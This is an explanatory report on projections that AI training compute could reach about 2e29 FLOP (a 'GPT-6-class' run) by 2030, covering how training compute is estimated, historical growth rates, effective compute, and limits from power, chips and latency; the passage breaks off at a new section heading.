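# The projected growth in AI training compute from GPT-4 to a GPT-6-class model by 2030, and the role of better algorithms

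## What would count as a GPT-6-class model?

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved largely because developers have used more and more computation to train them. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, projected that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 2e29 arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A similar ratio separates GPT-4 from GPT-2, released in 2019, so forecasters began calling a model of the projected size "GPT-6". The label became awkward in September 2026, when OpenAI released a product named GPT-6 Astra that used far less computation than the forecasters had in mind.

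### Training and how to count it

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. To train it, a developer splits text into tokens, which on average are somewhat shorter than an English word, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some skill at tasks like arithmetic and programming, since all of these help with prediction.

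A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in its training run, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The total depends on both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, because training runs each token through the model's parameters. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, needs about 100 times the compute.

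FLOP/s measures speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in wide use in 2024, peaks at about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. At peak speed, one H100 would need more than 600 years to do the 2e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, so developers run many chips at once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips of an older Nvidia type for 90 to 100 days.

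The prediction stage described above is called pre-training. Post-training comes afterwards and teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI notes that until recently most models received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Post-training therefore added little to the total, but it has since grown, and Transformer reports that its cost is becoming comparable to that of pre-training.

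Training compute counts both stages of the final run but not the experiments before it, so it can be a misleading measure of the effort behind a model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

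Developers are willing to pay for larger training runs because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls as compute grows. The curve is smooth, so a formula fitted to small runs gives a usable forecast for a large one. Each further tenfold increase in compute still lowers the loss, though by less than the one before. The formula forecasts only the loss, and how much a given drop in loss improves, say, legal reasoning is much less predictable, especially after post-training. Epoch AI attributes most of the gains in pre-training to compute, but says the relative importance of compute is less clear once post-training is included.

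### The GPT series as a measure of scale

In OpenAI's early releases, each whole-number version happened to take about 100 times more compute than the last. The lower rows of this table extend that pattern past GPT-4.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 2e21 | 1/10,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | somewhat above 1e23 | about 1/100 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2e25 | 1 |
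| "GPT-5-class", by extrapolation | about 2e27 | 100 |
| "GPT-6-class", by extrapolation | about 2e29 | 10,000 |

The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from Epoch AI, which also describes 1e23 FLOP as roughly the scale of GPT-3 in its database *Large-Scale AI Models*. Two 100-fold increases from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP give 2e29 FLOP for a GPT-6-class model, 10,000 times as much compute. If a developer split the increase evenly between model size and data, the model would have about 100 times GPT-4's parameters and train on about 100 times as many tokens.

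These numbers are less certain than they appear. Developers often leave out the details needed to calculate a model's training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, calls the task challenging. Another set of estimates puts GPT-2 at 4e21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 8e24 to 4e25, a ratio of 2,000 to 10,000. It seems best to treat 2e29 FLOP as a round number that forecasters have settled on. For most purposes, a run of 1e29 FLOP would belong in the same class.

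The GPT series also tracks training compute for language models more than for AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were each trained with more than 1e23 FLOP in 2017, two years before OpenAI released GPT-2, which used a small fraction of that compute.

Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Since then, the number in a model's name has been a poor guide to the size of its training run.

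Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest data centers running in late 2025, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At that pace, a single GPT-6-class run of 2e29 FLOP would take about 36 years.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

Models improve with more compute, but also when researchers find better ways to use each operation, such as a network design that learns faster or a method for filtering out useless text. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, adds larger and better datasets as a third driver, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Most measurements of algorithmic progress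 count at least part of the improvement in data as an algorithmic gain.

The two kinds of growth multiply, because a more efficient algorithm gets more out of every operation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2e26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's compute, using algorithms three times as efficient as GPT-4's. The model should perform about as well as one trained with 6e26 FLOP, 30 times GPT-4's compute, using GPT-4's algorithms. The 6e26 FLOP is the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, here the date of GPT-4.

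Forecasters like effective compute because it puts gains from compute and algorithms on one scale. The best-known example is *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tells readers to count orders of magnitude. The abstract for a seminar that year, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), gives an estimate of about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so the two together would multiply effective compute by ten every year. Aschenbrenner adds gains from what the abstract calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

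Anyone can in principle check how many FLOP a training run used, but effective compute is harder to measure because the efficiency multiplier depends on the chosen measure of performance and the size of the models compared. Critics of the idea object that many apparent multipliers improve only particular abilities, or rely on selected data that runs short at larger scales. If they are right, multiplying such gains together over six or seven orders of magnitude could greatly overstate the total.

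### Three meanings of "GPT-6"

Measured by raw compute, a GPT-6-class model is one trained with about 2e29 FLOP, whatever algorithms the developer uses. Epoch AI judged a training run of this size feasible by 2030. This definition is the relevant one for chips, electricity and cost, because those depend on how many operations the data center has to carry out.

Other forecasters define the generations by effective compute. One such definition sets each generation at about a 500-fold increase, with the usual 100-fold coming from raw compute and a further fivefold from better algorithms. GPT-6, two generations after GPT-4, would therefore need 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. A developer could reach that with a much smaller training run if algorithms improved fast enough. If they had become 1,000 times as efficient since GPT-4, the run would need only 250 times GPT-4's raw compute, or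 5e27 FLOP, which is one fortieth of the figure under the raw-compute definition.

Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In 2025, one forecaster who counted effective compute estimated that a "GPT-6" training run in 2028 would cost about $6 billion. Another, who counted raw compute, estimated that the hardware for one would cost about $360 billion. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers a single run, while the second covers building the whole system, which a developer could keep using. Much of the rest comes from the difference between effective and raw compute.

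OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not discuss the model's size or architecture. Whatever they are, that many GPUs running for even 120 days would fall far short of 2e29 FLOP. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developers and users intend). A version number can reflect all of that, or marketing, without any fixed increase in compute.

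From here on, "GPT-6-class model" means a model trained with about 2e29 FLOP of raw compute, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. "GPT-6 Astra" refers to the product. Forecasts based on effective compute are labeled as such.

### Why forecasters and regulators care

AI forecasters use the projection to estimate how much more the current approach could improve AI, and by when. Epoch AI suggests that another 10,000-fold increase in training compute might change AI as drastically as the last one did, from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem-solving. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI made its projection, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes between six and seven years. If power, chips or money ran short before then, progress would be slower than in forecasts that assume steady growth in compute, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

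Compute appeals to regulators because they can set a limit on it before anyone knows what a model can do. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks use a fixed threshold of 1e23 FLOP. A GPT-6-class training run would use two million times that much. Epoch AI itself defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute at its release, so the threshold changes as new models are released.

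A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training compute grows and algorithms improve. With more compute, more ordinary models cross it. Among models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at an estimated 3.8e25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26, about twelve times as much. Better algorithms let capable models stay below the threshold. If a government set a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to catch models as capable as GPT-4, and algorithms then became ten times as efficient, a developer could match GPT-4 with 2e24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Regulators would also need to know how much compute a developer had used, and for many notable models, including Claude 3, the developer has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

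## How do forecasters measure training compute and its growth?

Most figures for training compute, including the 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, are outsiders' estimates. Estimators either count the arithmetic operations that training the model must have required or calculate how many the chips could have done in the time. They then fit a line through many such estimates to get a growth rate for projecting future compute. The choice of which models to fit, and from what date, can shift the projection by years, while an error in any single estimate usually shifts it by months.

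### Counting from the model

When a token passes through a network, each parameter multiplies one number, and the network adds the result to a running sum. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore costs about two operations per parameter. A backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the software has two things to compute for each layer on the way back: the correction to that layer's parameters, and the error to hand to the layer before it. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six:

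training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

Training compute is easy to estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, because Meta published the details. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 FLOP, which corresponds to training on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The factor of six is a shortcut that can overestimate compute, because some parameters aren't used in arithmetic, such as the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. In the original transformer of 2017, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, those tables held about 62 million of the 213 million parameters. The shortcut gives 9.6e18 FLOP for that model, while Epoch AI gets 7e18 by counting layer by layer. The shortcut works better for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where the tables make up a much smaller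 share. Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and when a component fails, the whole run may have to restart from a saved copy. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs.

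Estimates of GPT-4's training compute rest largely on rumour because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the hardware used to train it. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a post on the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) reported details they had gathered from many sources. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, puts the number of Nvidia A100 chips at about 25,000. A year later, Patel and Nishball (2024) put it at about 20,000 in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, also on SemiAnalysis.

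| Input | 2023 leak | 2024 version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 chips | about 25,000 | about 20,000 | rumour |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 3.12e14 FLOP/s | 3.12e14 FLOP/s | Nvidia's specification |
| Length of run | 90–100 days | 90–100 days | rumour |
| Utilisation | 32–36% | about 42%, implied by the total | rumour |
| Total | 2.15e25 FLOP | 2.15e25 FLOP | rumour |

With the middle values from the 2023 leak, 25,000 chips at 3.12e14 FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 7.8e18 FLOP/s. At 34% utilisation they do 2.65e18 operations a second. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, that comes to 2.2e25 FLOP. The chips' peak speed is the only input that anyone can look up.

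Both versions seem to go back to SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on the total is weak confirmation. Still, the estimate only ranges from 1.7e25 FLOP, for the smaller cluster at the lower utilisation, to 2.7e25 FLOP, for the larger cluster at the higher one. Epoch AI, whose own estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP, cites GPT-4 in its documentation as an example of a "speculative" entry, meaning one with a 90% interval of 31-fold in either direction. That interval seems too wide for the compute figure. For the true number to be 31 times higher, OpenAI would have needed nearly ten times the larger reported cluster, running at full peak speed for 100 days. The interval may be this wide partly because the label covers whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain.

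### What complicates the count

Many recent models, reportedly including GPT-4, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Computation for a token uses only the parameters it passes through, so the formula should count only those. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. Using all 1.8 trillion in the formula would overstate its compute, possibly several-fold.

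Measured training compute also depends on the number format. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Patel and Nishball reported that developers were reaching up to 35% utilisation in 8-bit training and 40% in 16-bit. At those rates, 100,000 H100s would do about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers and 3.4e26 with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's database counts operations equally in any format, so a developer who switched to 8-bit would appear to have raised its training compute by 75% with the same chips, equivalent to about four months of growth at 5x a year. Comparing runs at a fixed format avoids this problem. Lee used 16-bit speeds throughout to calculate how many GPT-4-sized runs the Atlanta data center could do.

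Forecasters could easily ignore post-training when it took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's documentation puts compute for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column from the main total, so the total could leave out much of the compute for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token also doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, because the model first has to generate its attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may train on only some of them. In the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, most of the compute went into simulating games to generate data, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

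Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises a similar question. Suppose a large model with 2 trillion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, using 4e24 FLOP. A developer then trains a smaller model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens and 9 trillion others, which takes 6e24 FLOP. The smaller model's training compute is either 6e24 or 1e25 FLOP, depending on whether it includes the compute used to generate the synthetic tokens.

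The European Commission's (2025) guidelines under the EU's AI Act include an annex on estimating training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and may use either the hardware method or the operation count. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice* reports that developers' estimates must be within 30% of the true figure. That is a reasonable requirement for a developer with its own logs, but outsiders can rarely be that accurate. For example, Epoch AI could only narrow the size of GPT-4.5's training cluster to between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

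When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0e24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6e24. An overestimate like this is expected when a developer gets unusually good results from its compute.

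Better algorithms push all such estimates upward over time, since a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing only models of similar efficiency. It does not apply the method to reasoning models, which score higher by using more compute while answering. It also warns against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute, since the estimates are themselves inferred from performance.

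### From estimates to a growth rate

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950. Its trend analyses mostly use the "notable" ones, which qualify by, for example, being highly cited, setting a record on a recognised benchmark, or being widely used. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the analysts fit a line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, and the slope gives the growth factor per year. To estimate the uncertainty in the slope, they repeatedly resample the models at random, allowing repeats, and refit the line. The 90% interval contains the middle 90% of the resulting slopes.

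The interval therefore measures how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample. It does not cover later changes in the growth rate or errors that all the estimates share. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would shift upward but its slope would stay the same. Errors that grow over time would change the slope. Two plausible sources of such errors are the move to 8-bit numbers and growing secrecy, which forces estimators to rely more on benchmark scores.

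Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which uses data up to May of that year, gives quite different growth rates for different groups of models. The last row of this table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The interval in that row comes from Epoch AI's published summary of its findings.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
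| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Ten largest, with the two AlphaGo programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| Five largest language models | 2020 to late 2026 | 5x | 4x–6x |

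The usual summary, about 4x a year across AI since 2010 and 5x a year for leading language models since 2020, seems fair. Language models as a group grew faster, at 9.5x a year, because they started far below the largest AI systems and had caught up by about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The two AlphaGo programs used so much compute in 2017 that including them makes later growth look slower and lowers the estimate from 4.2x to 3.3x. I find it a little uncomfortable that two game-playing programs can change the estimate that much, and Epoch AI itself says it is not confident in its reading of the slowdown around 2018. The number of models in the top group matters less, since Epoch AI tried sizes from one to 20 and found the growth rates relatively stable.

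A growth rate can be almost meaningless if it isn't based on the top models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that the training compute of the median notable model rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The first jump probably reflects a change in which kinds of model counted as notable more than a change in how developers trained them. At 1.35-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 31 years. The median also has little bearing on whether one developer could do one enormous training run.

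Epoch AI also checked its growth rates against history. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there would put the largest model at about 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, and 5x a year would put it at 3e25. GPT-4, at about 2e25, falls in between. However, GPT-4 was in the data that produced the 4x and 5x rates, which made the test easier to pass. A forecaster using only models from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models or 6.9x for the largest ones, and would have predicted between 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP. GPT-4 is within that range, but the range spans nearly a factor of ten for a forecast less than three years ahead.

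### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into the terms of the hardware formula. Among the ten largest models at any time, the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Larger clusters account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures directly, because the database lacks some details for many models. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, so Epoch AI left it out.

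Some of these components can keep growing for longer than others. Developers can buy more chips as long as they have the money and electricity, and chips have improved steadily for a long time. But developers cannot keep lengthening training runs for many more years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two factors continued as before, training compute would grow by about 2.4x a year.

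### How long a 10,000-fold increase takes

At a constant rate, the time needed is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A 10,000-fold increase at 5x a year takes 4 divided by 0.70, or 5.7 years. The table shows the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and then from the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI's summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. A GPT-6-class model would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4.

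| Growth per year | Years for 10,000-fold | Date, counting from GPT-4 | Date, counting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 5.7 | late 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 4x | 6.6 | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| 3x | 8.4 | mid-2031 | end of 2030 |
| 2.5x | 10.0 | spring 2033 | early 2032 |

A projection of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 therefore needs growth of about 4x a year, a little below the recent trend. At 3x a year, whether compute reaches that level depends on the starting point. The 2.5x row matches the annual growth that *Trends in AI* reports for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which is down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest run used a constant share of the world's chips for a constant number of days, its compute would also grow at roughly 2.5x a year. To grow faster, the leading developer has to use a larger share of the chips, run them for longer, or get more computation out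 of each one.

The two date columns agree at 4x because growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was about 3.9x a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 it was about 4.3x. Both are below the 5x a year that Epoch AI reports for the same era, which it also gives as a roughly 10,000-fold rise since 2020. The difference comes mostly from the starting point. GPT-3 was far larger than most other leading language models of 2020, so a line through the whole group starts lower and climbs more steeply than a line from one record-holder to the next. The record-holders are arguably the better guide to the size of the single largest run, but there are so few of them that one unusual model can change the answer.

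Models are also released some time after they are trained. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which extrapolates growth at 4.6x a year, notes that its data cover only publicly known models. A developer could finish a GPT-6-class run some months before outsiders could include it in their data, or could keep the model private.

The best-known official extrapolation shows how much depends on the baseline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that if growth of 5x a year continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than at the time of writing. This is consistent with five years of growth, to the end of 2030, which gives a factor of 3,125. But the summary of the same chapter gives a 125-fold increase by 2030, which is only three years' growth at that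 rate, and a technical supplement gives a 10,000-fold increase measured from GPT-4. The 10,000-fold increase leads to a run of 2e29 FLOP, the size of a GPT-6-class run. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, a 3,000-fold increase would lead to 1.5e30 FLOP, more than seven times that size, and a 125-fold increase to about 6e28 FLOP, less than a third of it.

### The largest run and the best model

All of these trends rank models by compute, which can differ from ranking them by capability. Patel and Nishball pointed out in 2024 that Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B had each used about as much compute as GPT-4 or more without gaining new capabilities, and blamed inferior architectures. A developer may also train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run for millions of users. Post-training can also make a model much more capable with comparatively little compute.

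GPT-5 is the clearest example of a more capable model that probably came from a smaller training run. Bengio and colleagues note that it scores higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A forecast of a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 is about the largest run, and the most capable model that year could come from a smaller one.

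## How did a 10,000-fold scale-up by 2030 come to be judged feasible?

The 10,000-fold figure comes from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an Epoch AI study published in August 2024. The study extrapolated from the largest training runs at the time, which had used about 5e25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at 4x a year would bring them to roughly 2e29. The analysts then checked whether limits on electricity, chips, training data or latency (the unavoidable delays that set a minimum length for a run) would prevent this growth.

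For electricity and chips, the analysts projected the total supply in 2030, mostly from the plans of utilities and manufacturers. They estimated what share of that supply one developer could put into one training run, then converted that share into FLOP with the hardware formula, assuming a run of two to nine months. Nearly every input was a range, so the results in this table are also ranges, each an 80% interval.

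| Constraint | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | (no supply to share) | 3e30–1e32 |

A training run has to stay within all of these limits at once. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the power limit first and the chip limit second, and considered the data limit the most uncertain.

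### Power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, so Epoch AI estimated 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 MW for the whole cluster. A GPT-6-class run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. With nothing else changed, it would need 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all US power stations.

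Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

- **Chip efficiency (4x).** The FLOP/s that AI chips deliver per watt had grown by 1.28x a year since 2010, which compounds to about fourfold by 2030.
- **8-bit arithmetic (2x).** Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit ones would roughly double the operations per watt.
- **Longer runs (3x).** Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. Six more years of that would turn 72 days into about 216.

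Together these changes make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 MW is 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6 GW. The third change only spreads the same energy consumption over more days, whereas the other two save energy. The 6 GW figure therefore holds only if developers let their runs get that long.

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power, short of 6 GW. In 2024 the largest industrial consumers, such as aluminium smelters, drew around 1 GW. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus of up to 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that 5 GW would be hard to find. Northern Virginia, the country's biggest data-center hub, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centers.

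Even a 5 GW campus would barely be enough for a GPT-6-class run. With the expected gains in efficiency, it could perform about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, a third of the compute required. Epoch AI reached 2e29 FLOP by assuming a run of more than 300 days, longer than the nine-month maximum it set elsewhere in the same study.

A developer could get more power by training one model across several sites. To estimate how much, Epoch AI started with the capacity of all US data centers, about 40 GW, and projected that it would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Websites, ordinary cloud services and other non-AI uses would take up 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the most AI capacity would hold 33% of it and could use 80% of its share for one training run. That run would have about 8 GW, or 26% of US AI capacity.

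The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it changes a lot when either one changes. Epoch AI considered total growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. At 10%, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, and the largest run would get 3 GW. At 20%, AI would have about 60 GW and the largest run 16 GW. A final range as wide as 2 to 45 GW therefore seems about right.

The analysts cautiously assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and outside forecasters expected, although a developer could pay for new power stations of its own. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, and the US added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the US were waiting about five years for a grid connection.

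### Chips

AI processors need a constant stream of data, so manufacturers use advanced packaging to mount them right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. In 2024 both the packaging and the memory were scarce. At the end of 2023, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, could package about 15,000 wafers a month, each a silicon disc that yields about 28 H100s. Makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold almost all their output until 2026.

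Silicon was easier to get than packaging or memory. Two million H100s, the highest forecast for 2024, would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant type of production line. Epoch AI therefore based its projection on packaging and memory, where announced expansions pointed to growth of 30% to 100% a year, and assumed that chips would also get 44% faster each year.

The median estimate was that a single developer could put 100 million H100-equivalents into one run, after allowing for chips held by rival companies and chips used to serve users. That would support 9e29 FLOP. A GPT-6-class run would need only 16 million H100s for six months, at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation. Even the low end of the range, 20 million, could complete it in about five months.

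Later data support this part of the study. If one developer's 100 million chips are 26% of the total, the world would need nearly 400 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That total would have to grow 1.8x a year to reach 400 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts recent growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at 2.5x a year.

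### Latency

Adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely, because some parts of training have to happen in order. The software has to adjust the parameters after each batch of tokens before it can start on the next, which passes through the adjusted model. The layers of the network also have to wait for one another, since each works on the output of the one before. A developer can spread a batch over many thousands of chips, but the shortest possible run is still:

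minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

The obvious remedy is to use fewer, larger batches, which works up to a point. Each batch is a sample of the training data that the software uses to estimate how best to adjust the parameters. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but once the estimate is good, further tokens add little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines this threshold, the critical batch size, by the number of steps a model needs to reach a fixed loss. At first, doubling the batch roughly halves that number. Beyond the critical batch size, the number falls much more slowly, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

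Epoch AI based its estimate of the time per layer on experiments in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). On Nvidia's A100, a single matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from chips within one server takes about another 9.2. Each layer requires four of these multiplications in sequence, and every batch goes through each layer twice, forward and backward. That makes eight steps of 13.7 microseconds, or about 110 microseconds per layer.

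The analysts then asked how large a model could finish training in nine months if each layer took 120 microseconds per batch and each batch held 60 million tokens, the rumoured batch size for GPT-4. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Under these assumptions, the largest model would have about 700 trillion parameters and train on 14 quadrillion tokens. It would have roughly 900 layers, so each batch would take just over a tenth of a second, and training would take about 230 million batches. At six operations per parameter per token, the run would use about 6e31 FLOP.

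A model that large would need chips in different servers to combine their results, which could raise the delay to 400 microseconds per layer and lower the limit to 7e30 FLOP. Epoch AI put the limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP after allowing for uncertainty and for a critical batch size that probably grows with the model. A GPT-6-class run is well below that range. By the same formula, latency would allow such a run to finish in as little as 26 days, even at 400 microseconds per layer and with no growth in batch size.

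Moving data sets a tighter limit. When a developer splits a matrix multiplication among more chips, each chip gets a smaller block of the work. The arithmetic in a block scales like the volume of a cube, and the data the chip has to receive scales like the cube's surface area. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so the chips spend more time waiting for data.

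Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this problem and found that utilisation in a three-month run starts to fall at about 1e28 FLOP. The best server-to-server connections available in 2024 would raise that threshold to about 1e30 FLOP. Above 1e31 FLOP, a three-month run is impossible however many chips are used. A GPT-6-class run is 20 times the first threshold and a fifth of the second. It therefore looks feasible with very good networking, though Epoch AI's assumption of 40% utilisation could prove optimistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expect real training runs to do somewhat worse than their model.

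Larger batches would relax both limits. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. Epoch AI's 2024 study had assumed that it grows with the cube root of model size, so the latency cap is probably higher than that study suggests.

### Training across distant sites

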